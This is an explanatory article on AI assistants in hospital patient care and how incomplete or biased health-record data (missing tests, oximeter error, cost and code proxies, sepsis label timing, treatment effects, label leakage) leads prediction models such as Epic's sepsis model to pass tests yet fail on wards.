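# Safety risks of AI assistants in hospital patient care when their training data is incomplete or flawed

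## What does an AI assistant do in a hospital's patient-care system?

A hospital records each patient's tests, notes, orders and treatment in an electronic health record (EHR). "AI assistant" is a loose term for software that works on that record. The software may estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, condense weeks of notes into a page, suggest a treatment, or draft the order for it. An older term, clinical decision support, covers the part of this software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient.

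Much of this AI comes from the companies that sell hospitals their electronic health record systems. Epic, the largest, has 43.7% of the acute-care market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Oracle sells the system formerly called Cerner Millennium.

### One patient, from the emergency department to discharge

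An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman, comes to the emergency department with a fever, a cough and a fast pulse. By late 2026, hospitals were using or trying out every tool in her story, though no single hospital would have them all because some come from competing vendors.

A triage nurse records the patient's temperature and blood pressure, and a doctor examines her. Oracle's assistant drafts the doctor's note. According to Oracle (2026), the software uses the triage notes and what staff document at the first and later examinations to describe the reason for the visit, medical history, risk factors, findings and earlier treatment. The doctor edits the draft and signs it.

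On the ward, a second piece of software recalculates her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive. If the score crosses a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed, is the best-known system of this kind.

When the doctor chooses a treatment, an Epic feature called Best Care Choices shows how similar patients responded to different options, using de-identified records from Cosmos, the company's research database. This comparison is weaker evidence than a trial because the records are observational, and sicker patients may have received one drug more often than another. Once the doctor orders an antibiotic, a pharmacist has to verify the order. At Advocate Health, a US health system, software prepares the pharmacist's summary of the patient's history,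 medications and progress notes, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026).

*Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a tool that turns a nurse's spoken bedside observations into entries in the record's structured fields for vital signs, fluid measurements and clinical assessments. The tool also writes a summary for shift handover that combines notes, orders, current medications and recent laboratory trends. Sepsis scores typically use vital signs, so the tool's entries can become another system's input, and the night nurse may start from a summary of both systems' output.

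Planning for discharge begins while the patient is still ill. ECU Health in North Carolina uses software to summarise records before the meetings at which staff discuss what is keeping each patient in hospital. HLTH reports that users at first found the summaries too long, and ECU Health changed the model's instructions. Other software helps to manage beds and staffing. When the patient leaves, Epic's assistant can help with the discharge summary. Epic says clinicians finish these summaries 20–30% faster with it, according to TechTarget. If a test result arrives late, the same assistant can draft a plain-language message about it for a clinician to review and edit, as it does at Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston.

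### Prediction models, language-model assistants and agents

These tools differ most in how far they can go before a person agrees to anything.

| | Takes in | Produces | May do without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction model** | Chosen fields of the record, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results | A risk score for one outcome, such as sepsis | Display the score or send an alert |
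| **Language-model assistant** | Notes, results, past orders, recorded speech | Summaries, advice, draft notes and draft orders | Display its text; a draft note or order waits for a clinician |
| **Agent** | The same material, plus responses from other software or from callers | Actions, such as a booking, a message or an order | Whatever the hospital has permitted |

Approval covers only some of what the assistant produces. Doctors sign orders, but staff also act on risk scores and handover summaries that nobody signs.

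Vendors use the word "agent" more broadly than the table does. Oracle calls its drafting tool the Clinical AI Agent, although a clinician reviews and signs what it writes. Advocate Health's pharmacy software is also called an autonomous agent, but it writes summaries for pharmacists, which makes it a language-model assistant. Advocate's tools for infusion scheduling and patient messages are closer to agents. A clearer example is the voice agent on Duke Cancer Institute's nurse triage line, which responds to some callers before a nurse does. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on 3 December that the institute was extending it to all eight of its North Carolina sites after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

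Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, propose stricter oversight for riskier uses. They would allow chart summaries for a clinician's review under ordinary professional oversight. They want risk alerts and medication summaries to have validation on local patients, mandatory human review and a way to report errors. They would avoid autonomous prescribing and unsupervised patient triage without formal evidence and governance. Ordinary oversight may be too lenient for chart summaries, since a covering doctor may rely heavily on one at night.

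### What was in use in late 2026

Epic's AI is called Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients, and Penny for billing and operations. More than 85% of Epic's customers were using some of it by March, according to the company's *Real results right now* (2026). Art summarises a patient's chart for clinicians to read before a visit, a feature that ran over 16 million times a month in February, by Epic's count. More than 300 organisations were using Art's summaries by August. Art also has a charting function that listens to a visit, drafts the note and queues up orders. Epic released it for outpatient clinics in February, and Houston Methodist became the first to use it for bedside nursing in March. By August, Fierce Healthcare reported, 11 health systems had the nursing version and nearly 60 organisations had Best Care Choices.

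Emmie books appointments, explains bills and takes payments, and at some health systems it now answers patients' health questions using their own records. More than 200 organisations use Penny to automate professional billing codes. Ergo Visit compiles and summarises patient information for clinicians for outpatient visits. Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first system to adopt it.

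Oracle's assistant for hospital nurses went on sale in the United States on 14 September 2026, about two years after the doctors' version, as Hughes (2026), in *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*, reported. BayCare Health System in Florida was among the first to evaluate it on its wards. The doctors' version gained several functions during the year:

- In February it began drafting orders for tests, imaging and prescriptions. Oracle (2026) explains that the software works from the conversation, the patient's order history and the physician's own ordering favourites, and that the physician then reviews the order.
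- In March its note-drafting reached inpatient wards and emergency departments.
- In August came dictation and help with chart review, which Oracle (2026) announced as available in the United States.

Much of what vendors present on stage is not yet widely in use in hospitals. Epic's Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code, has early adopters but will not be widely available until 2027. Curiosity, a model that forecasts outcomes such as readmission and stroke, is expected in March 2027, and twenty organisations are working to validate it. Penny is meant to complete coding and appeals independently "over time". Epic is exploring agents for routine visits, according to the headline of *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026). Oracle's product page lists discharge-readiness tracking and referral coordination as "planned".

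Reports differ on when Epic's AI agents can connect to other companies' software. In October, Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic had launched a capability that lets its agents find information and perform tasks in outside applications. A month later, Deans (2026) reported in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that Epic planned such connections for 2027, along with connections that would let outside agents work within Epic. The Epic executive quoted by Deans did not specify which clinical functions those outside agents could use.

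Nearly all the adoption figures come from vendors or their customers, and they are counts of users, summaries and hours saved. They are decent evidence that the tools are widespread, but not that patients do better. Citing the JAMA Summit on AI, a meeting organised by the medical journal JAMA, Abdelqader and colleagues note that many widely adopted tools have not been rigorously tested for clinical effectiveness.

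### How a model learns from past records

A prediction model learns from examples. Developers collect past hospital stays and turn each into a row of numbers, such as the patient's age, pulse, temperature and white-cell count at some moment in the stay. They label each row with the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict. For sepsis, the label might be 1 if the record shows that the patient developed it and 0 if not.

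Much clinical AI extends logistic regression, an older statistical technique that shows the principle well. The model multiplies each input *x* by a weight *b*, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

During training, a program compares the predicted risks with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, repeating this until further changes no longer help. If patients with a fast pulse had the label more often, other things being equal, the weight on pulse goes up. Deep learning uses many layers of calculation instead of a simple sum, but it can also be fitted to labels this way. The model receives no information about what sepsis is beyond the inputs and the label.

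Abdelqader and colleagues point out that developers can define sepsis by billing codes, surveillance definitions, clinicians' notes or the treatment given, and that each choice produces a different model. Suppose the 71-year-old has pneumonia and her doctor, unsure whether she also has sepsis, treats her for it as a precaution. A label based on treatment may count her as a sepsis case, while one based on billing codes counts her only if someone enters the code for sepsis.

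Language models learn mainly from text. Developers first train a model to predict the next word fragment across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. When a nurse asks for a summary, the software gives the patient's notes to the model, which generates the summary. Faulty data can therefore enter through the training material or the patient's record.

Curiosity combines the two approaches. Epic trained it on Cosmos, which covers more than 320 million patients. It generates likely sequences of future care, whereas an ordinary prediction model gives one score. Yale researchers tested it on 3,000 patients who had left the emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain. It outperformed a conventional model at predicting hospital admission after a return visit.

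### Testing a model on 1,000 patients

To test a prediction model, developers compare its scores with the labels of patients they left out of training. Suppose 4% of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model has a *sensitivity* of 60%, meaning it flags 60% of the patients who develop sepsis. Its *specificity* is 88%, meaning it leaves 88% of the other patients unflagged.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
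|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 24 | 115 | 139 |
| **No alert** | 16 | 845 | 861 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The model flags 24 of the 40 cases and misses 16. It also raises about 115 false alerts, because it flags 12% of a large healthy group. The *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have or go on to develop the condition, is 24 / 139, or about 17%. A nurse who answers six alerts will on average find one patient with sepsis.

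PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. In a unit where 20% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 120 true alerts and 96 false ones per 1,000 patients, a PPV of 56%. Accuracy is a poor guide to how useful such a model is. The model in the table classifies 87% of patients correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would classify 96% of the same patients correctly and miss every case of sepsis.

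Sensitivity, specificity and PPV depend on where the hospital sets the alert threshold, but the *AUROC* does not. It is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 40 patients with sepsis and the 960 without form 38,400 possible pairs, and an AUROC of 0.80 means the model ranks about 30,700 of them correctly.

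A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. Its predictions are *calibrated* if they match how often the outcome occurs, so among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should develop sepsis. If a fault halved every prediction, the ranking and the AUROC would not change. But a patient whose predicted risk should be 16% would get 8%, and a system with an alert threshold of 10% would not send an alert.

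Each of these measures treats the label as correct. If the label is wrong, a good result shows only that the model's output matches it.

### From the record to the patient

An error in such a system can reach a patient through a definite series of steps, and an early error passes through every later step until someone or something stops it. Staff write the *record*. Developers use many records for *training* and keep others for *testing*. At *installation*, the hospital connects the software to its own record fields and sets the thresholds. The system then produces an *output* about one person, which a nurse, doctor or pharmacist may *check*, unless an AI agent has already acted on it. Finally, the *patient* gets a treatment, such as an antibiotic, or waits for it.

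## How do hospital records teach a model the wrong thing?

Hospital staff keep records to treat patients, claim payment and report to authorities, so the records often lack what is needed to train a prediction model. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40 problems that arise between recording data at the bedside and producing the finished training data. Some are simple mistakes. For instance, most databases contain "test patients" that exist only so staff can try out new versions of the software.

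Other faults are harder to find because everyone involved did their job properly and still left a record that can mislead a model. This can happen when a doctor skips a test that a healthy-looking patient does not need, a nurse copies down the reading on a device, a clerk enters the diagnosis codes that matter for billing, or an intensive care team saves a patient who would otherwise have died.

### Tests that nobody ordered

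A laboratory result exists only because someone ordered the test. Doctors often order tests because they are worried, so the existence of a result can indicate something about the patient's condition even before anyone reads the number. Statisticians call this *informative missingness*.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, ending in 2006. For 233 of 272 types of laboratory test, whether a patient had the test was associated with their odds of being alive three years later, whatever the result. The timing of a test (the hour, the weekday and the gap since the previous test) predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests compared.

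The time of a white-cell count, a common test for infection, holds a lot of information about a patient's chances of survival. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, with survival of 93.0% if it was low and 91.4% if it was high. Doctors seldom draw blood at 4 am from someone who seems well. The models in this study were deliberately simple, using one kind of test at a time with age, sex and race, so a model with hundreds of inputs might depend less on timing.

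The trouble starts when developers prepare the data. Many models need a number in every field, so developers fill in the blanks, a step called *imputation*. One shortcut is to enter a normal value for any missing test result. Suppose doctors test 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. The shortcut would record normal lactate levels for the other 800, though no one measured them.

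| Lactate | Patients | Later deteriorate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, high | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Tested, normal | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Not tested | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| **"Normal" after filling the blanks** | **950** | **20** | **2.1%** |

Before the blanks were filled, a patient with a normal result had an 8% risk, because a doctor had been worried enough to order the test. Afterwards, her record looks the same as those of 800 people nobody thought to test. Unless other inputs separate them, the model gives all 950 patients a risk of 2.1%. With an alert threshold of 5%, the tested patient would no longer trigger an alert.

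*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) examined records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1990s. For 91% of them, the heart-rate field held a zero, which meant that staff had not measured the patient's heart rate or had assumed it was normal. The dataset had no heart rates between 40 and 120, so a model trained on it cannot distinguish a pulse of 65 from one of 115, although a nurse would.

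A better approach is to add an input that records whether and when each test took place. In the table, this would restore the separate risks of 8% and 1%. Agniel and colleagues recommend modelling such processes explicitly. But the new input reflects the hospital's testing habits as well as the patient's condition, and those habits vary between hospitals. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) found that a children's hospital in Toronto ran every test examined less often per inpatient day than Stanford's did. If a hospital started testing everyone's lactate on admission, having the test would no longer indicate that someone was worried about the patient, and the model would overestimate the risk of many healthy people.

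A model that has learned to treat a blank in the record as a good sign also endangers patients whom staff have overlooked. It will give a low risk score to someone who is getting sicker unnoticed, even though an alert would help that patient most.

Developers could remove all traces of hospital habits from a model's inputs. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, warn that this could ruin the model's performance because such traces are so common in clinical data. They add that human experts use the same clues, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why. Developers can instead measure how much a model depends on these traces. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists testing frequency and clinical suspicion among its sources of bias, and uses control analyses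 to estimate how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions. That estimate gives a hospital some idea of how much the model's performance could drop if its doctors order tests differently.

### Measurements that are wrong for some patients

A recorded value can also be wrong. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the red and infrared light that passes through. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and many devices read too high in people with darker skin.

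*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter read 92–96%, which most clinicians would find acceptable, the true value at the University of Michigan's hospital was below 88% in 11.7% of readings for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In a second group, from intensive care units at many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Doctors had ordered arterial samples for all these patients, so the rates may be different on an ordinary ward.

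Suppose the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia has dark skin, and the oximeter shows 94% when her true saturation is 87%. The sepsis model receives 94% and underestimates her risk. Better training on the same fields cannot fully solve this, because the record contains the same 94% for her and for a patient whose saturation really is 94%.

An oximeter's error can also affect the label the model learns from. Definitions of sepsis rely on a score for organ failure, and part of that score measures how well the lungs supply oxygen. The oxygen measurement should come from an arterial blood sample, but researchers often substitute the oximeter reading when there is no sample. If the oximeter reads too high, the score may miss a patient's failing lungs, and the record may label her as not having sepsis. If the model also predicts a low risk of sepsis, a test on these records would count its prediction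 as correct.

None of the remedies is complete:

- **Arterial samples** are accurate, but they are painful and intermittent. Doctors order them when they are worried, and a reassuring oximeter reading gives them less reason to worry.
- **Adjusting for race** is crude. Hospitals usually record a patient's race but not skin tone, so a fixed correction would be too large for some Black patients and would miss dark-skinned patients in other categories.
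- **Better devices** would help future patients. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates them, proposed in January 2025 that manufacturers test oximeters on more people and a wider range of skin tones. Old readings will stay in the training data, and a model trained on them may need adjustment when a hospital changes its devices.

Laboratory values have similar problems on a smaller scale. Guo and colleagues found that the Toronto and Stanford hospitals used notably different normal ranges for potassium and platelets. A model that relies on the "abnormal" flag instead of the number could receive different inputs for the same blood. Lasko and colleagues note that a single dataset may contain results in different units, some of them mislabeled.

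### Labels that stand in for something else

Developers can rarely train a model on exactly what clinicians care about, so they choose something in the record, called a *proxy*, and hope it is close enough.

#### Cost as a proxy for need

The best-known failure involved a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They also had its inputs and the label it was trained to predict, which outside researchers rarely get.

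The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would have revealed little wrong.

The algorithm's predictions of illness were much worse. At the 97th percentile of its score, above which patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that discrimination and barriers such as transport, work and distrust of the health system may explain the lower spending. They estimated that without the gap in illness,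 the Black share of patients who qualified automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final enrolment decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the score's bias against Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if enrolment had followed the score alone, and 26.9% if the hospital had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score.

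Changing the label reduced the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, and the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients fell by 84%.

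That experiment is strong evidence about the cause because the inputs and training method stayed the same, but it does not show that the new label is unbiased. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed conditions, and patients have fewer diagnoses when they see doctors less often. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a label, since it is well measured and predicts the use of care. Validating a label also requires checking whether it means the same thing for every group of patients.

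#### Diagnosis codes

A diagnosis code looks like a more direct label. To test how complete these codes are, Guo and colleagues compared them with laboratory results for seven conditions that a blood test can define, including anaemia, kidney injury and high potassium. The comparison covered about 244,000 admissions to the Toronto hospital, Stanford's children's hospital and Stanford's adult hospital.

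On average, only 20.3% of admissions with a condition had a code for it (the sensitivity), though admissions without the condition rarely had one (average specificity was 98.4%). In Toronto, 810 admissions had severely high potassium, which can stop the heart, but only 38 of them had a code for high potassium of any severity. A model trained on those codes would learn from hundreds of severe cases labelled as not having high potassium.

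Coding also varied between hospitals. Stanford's children's hospital recorded a code for high potassium in 1.4% of admissions and the Toronto hospital in 0.1%, although abnormal results were more common in Toronto. A risk model trained on Stanford's codes would look badly calibrated when tested against Toronto's, even if patients at both hospitals were equally ill.

Developers can use the laboratory results as labels instead. This works for potassium, but no single blood test defines sepsis or a stroke. Laboratory labels also miss untested patients and may include false alarms, such as a high potassium result caused by damaged blood cells releasing potassium into the sample.

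#### The onset of sepsis

Many sepsis models use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. A computer cannot read suspicion from old records, so researchers infer it from doctors' orders. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025), a patient has a suspected infection if a doctor ordered a blood culture within 24 hours after giving antibiotics, or gave antibiotics within 72 hours after ordering the culture. To be labeled with sepsis, the patient must also get worse on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores how well organs such as the lungs and kidneys work. The label therefore depends partly on what doctors did, and a patient whose sepsis no one suspected may be labeled as not having it.

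Training labels can also mark sepsis later than clinicians would start treating it. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three US medical centres descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that correctly predicts Sepsis-3 four hours ahead would therefore prompt treatment an average of three hours later than these clinicians would have started it.

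All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey does not show how many patients without it the clinicians would have treated. Clinicians may also act faster in a survey than on a busy ward. But evidence from practice agrees with the survey. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, signs of treatment came before the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of cases at one medical centre. Such signs can also reveal the answer to a model during testing, a fault called label leakage.

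Developers often start the positive label before onset. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) uses a public dataset that marks patients as positive from six hours before onset, which it defines similarly. If the survey's average held for those patients, a model that detected every case at the first positive hour would still do so an hour later than the clinicians did.

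Another remedy is to compare alerts with the moment when clinicians recognise sepsis, as shown by their orders for antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) did this for the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems. Among the cases the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the systems. This comparison is more useful than the time to Sepsis-3, but clinicians' orders would be an imperfect training label, because a model trained to predict them would also learn clinicians' delays and unnecessary antibiotic orders.

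The definition of sepsis is still changing. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that "suspected infection" has no objective, uniform standard, and that a revised organ-failure score, SOFA-2, came out in 2025. Older models may therefore predict sepsis under a different definition from the one their hospital now uses.

### Outcomes that treatment has changed

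Death is a much clearer label than sepsis, but it can also mislead a model. In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted and the others treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A simpler method, which produced readable rules, found that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die.

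Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The invented figures below show how this misleads a model.

| | Patients | Care they received | Deaths in the record | Deaths if all had gone home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
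| **No asthma** | 900 | Ordinary ward | 90 (10%) | 135 (15%) |
| **Asthma** | 100 | Intensive care | 5 (5%) | 30 (30%) |

The last column is the one that matters for deciding whom to send home, and no hospital has it. A model trained on the record compares 5% with 10%. In a logistic regression with asthma as its only input, the weight on asthma would be the logarithm of the ratio of the odds:

ln[(5/95) ÷ (90/810)] ≈ −0.75

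The minus sign means that asthma lowers the predicted risk. For patients sent home, the correct weight would be ln[(30/70) ÷ (135/765)], or about +0.89. The model describes the record accurately, but a hospital that used it to choose patients for home treatment would first send home some of those in the greatest danger.

This did not happen to real patients, because the researchers noticed the rule and decided not to use the neural networks. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they had no way to find similar patterns inside the networks. They chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but had visible weights. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate type of model that shows the effect of each input as a graph. It learned the same rule about asthma, and it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably for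 similar reasons. The original project had not recognised either of these two links.

Their remedy was to edit the model so that asthma either had no effect on the predicted risk or raised it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents software for this kind of editing and describes its correction for asthma as conservative, because the true risk may be higher than average. The right value can't be determined from the records alone, so an expert has to choose it. Editing also works only if someone can see the pattern and finds it suspicious. Deleting asthma from the inputs is also unreliable, because the pneumonia data included wheezing, which could carry some of the same information.

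Lasko and colleagues think that editing misses the main problem. In their view, the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen without that care. The developers of a 1997 version had openly assumed that the two estimates would be similar for low-risk patients. If Lasko and colleagues are right, other inputs may be just as misleading as asthma even if they look medically sensible, so correcting only the odd ones leaves errors behind. Their objection is persuasive, although having a readable model did let people see that the assumption had failed.

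*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) cautions that adding treatment as another input may not be enough, because some recorded factors are themselves consequences of treatment and need different handling. Leaving treatment out is also risky. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) points out that a patient may have a low predicted risk because similar patients received good care, so giving this patient less care could cause harm.

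Causal methods try to estimate each patient's risk under a specified treatment. This requires records of similar patients who received different treatments, including the reasons for each choice. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, no method can estimate from the records alone how they would have done at home. A randomised trial could provide the missing comparison, but withholding intensive care from patients who probably need it would be unethical.

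The same problem limits newer tools such as Epic's Best Care Choices, because the record may not contain doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment. Once a prediction model is in use, its alerts also change who gets treated, which affects later models trained on the new records.

### Missing patients and the limits of more data

Some people hardly appear in the training data, perhaps because they have no insurance, live far from the hospital or get their care elsewhere. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) notes that one institution's record can lack critical events that took place at another.

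Developers often handle incomplete records by keeping only patients with plenty of data, which creates a different bias. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, so requiring a minimum amount of data removes mostly healthy people. Heavy users of care can also distort a model's inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) describes a stroke model in which sinusitis and colon cancer screening were significant predictors, although they were irrelevant to stroke and instead marked people who used a lot of health care. Such a model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

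A small group also has little influence on the overall results. Suppose a model detects only 30% of sepsis cases in a group that accounts for 2% of all cases, and 80% in everyone else. It detects 79% of cases overall, so a hospital that looked only at that number would not notice the problem.

The pneumonia data contained very few people over 95. Caruana and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death *fell* after age 100, and suspected this was an accident of the small sample. The predicted risk also jumped at about 86, which was harder to explain. It could have been another accident, or doctors might have treated patients over 85 differently. *Interpretability, Then What?* smooths out a jump at the same age. If different treatment caused the jump, smoothing it out would hide a real danger to those patients.

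More records can help when a group of patients is rare. A database such as Epic's Cosmos contains far more people over 100 than any one hospital's records do. But it also combines records from hospitals with different testing and coding habits, so developers still have to check the results for each group.

More records do not correct a biased label. As a training set grows, a model that fits it well gets closer to the average *label* for each kind of patient. Where the label is cost, that average is:

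average recorded cost = average cost if everyone got the care they needed − average shortfall in care

Training on more patients reduces random error but not bias. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so 100 times as many patients would reduce it to about a tenth. The bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in about 50,000 patients also appeared in the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients. In the asthma example, ten times as many patients would give the same weight of −0.75 with a narrower margin of error, which might make the model look more trustworthy.

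More *inputs* can even make things worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines this problem in cases that include choosing patients for extra care. An input can do harm if, with the other inputs held constant, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome. For example, living close to a specialist clinic might raise a person's medical costs while improving their health. A model trained on cost would then give that person priority over a sicker patient who lives far away.

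Developers need some other kinds of data, such as a sample of patients who all had the same test whether or not anyone was worried about them, or charts that clinicians have reviewed by hand. Both take staff time, so the samples are usually small. Chart review is also limited for sepsis, where *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* notes that it is inherently difficult to establish afterwards who had the condition, and that attempts to do so are hard to replicate.

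## Why can a flawed prediction model pass its tests and then fail on the ward?

A test on past records will miss any fault that those records share with the training data. The finished record of a stay also contains information that nobody had on the first night. A researcher can look back over the whole stay and pick out the model's highest score, while a nurse has to deal with each alert as it comes.

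### Answers hidden in the inputs

*Label leakage* means training or testing a model on information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. Billing codes are a common source. Suppose the 71-year-old woman with a fever and a cough develops septic shock on her third day and dies on her sixth. On the first night, her record shows little more than those two symptoms. After her death, a coder reads the notes and adds codes for pneumonia, septic shock and palliative care. A researcher who uses these codes to predict her death gives the model information that nobody had while she could still be saved.

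In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such codes can reveal about a patient's outcome. They trained three kinds of model on billing codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, 2.0% of which ended in death. All three predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.97. Published models that used the same data and many more kinds of input had done worse.

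In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. A high risk score based on a diagnosis of brain death doesn't help a doctor. Other leaks are harder to spot. One of the models relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such a minor problem when a patient is otherwise fairly stable, so the code pointed to a low risk of death.

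They also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event within the same admission, 37 used that admission's billing codes as inputs, although the documentation for both databases warns against it. The mistake is therefore common in research on public data, though commercial models may be better or worse. The count does not show how much each result was inflated, because some codes describe conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors knew about from the start.

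Keeping only the codes flagged "present on admission" would not solve the problem, because coders add that flag afterwards too. Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting data by when each item entered the electronic record, so that the model receives only what was there at the moment of prediction.

A doctor's orders can cause leakage even when a model uses only data available at the time of prediction. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order appears in the record at once, and a model that uses it can raise the patient's score within minutes. The resulting alert only repeats the doctor's own suspicion.

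### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. Epic developed it on data from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whose clinicians had been slow to give antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most. These patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

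In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, it trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought this definition matters less to hospitals and patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

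Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed more than 67% of the cases, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

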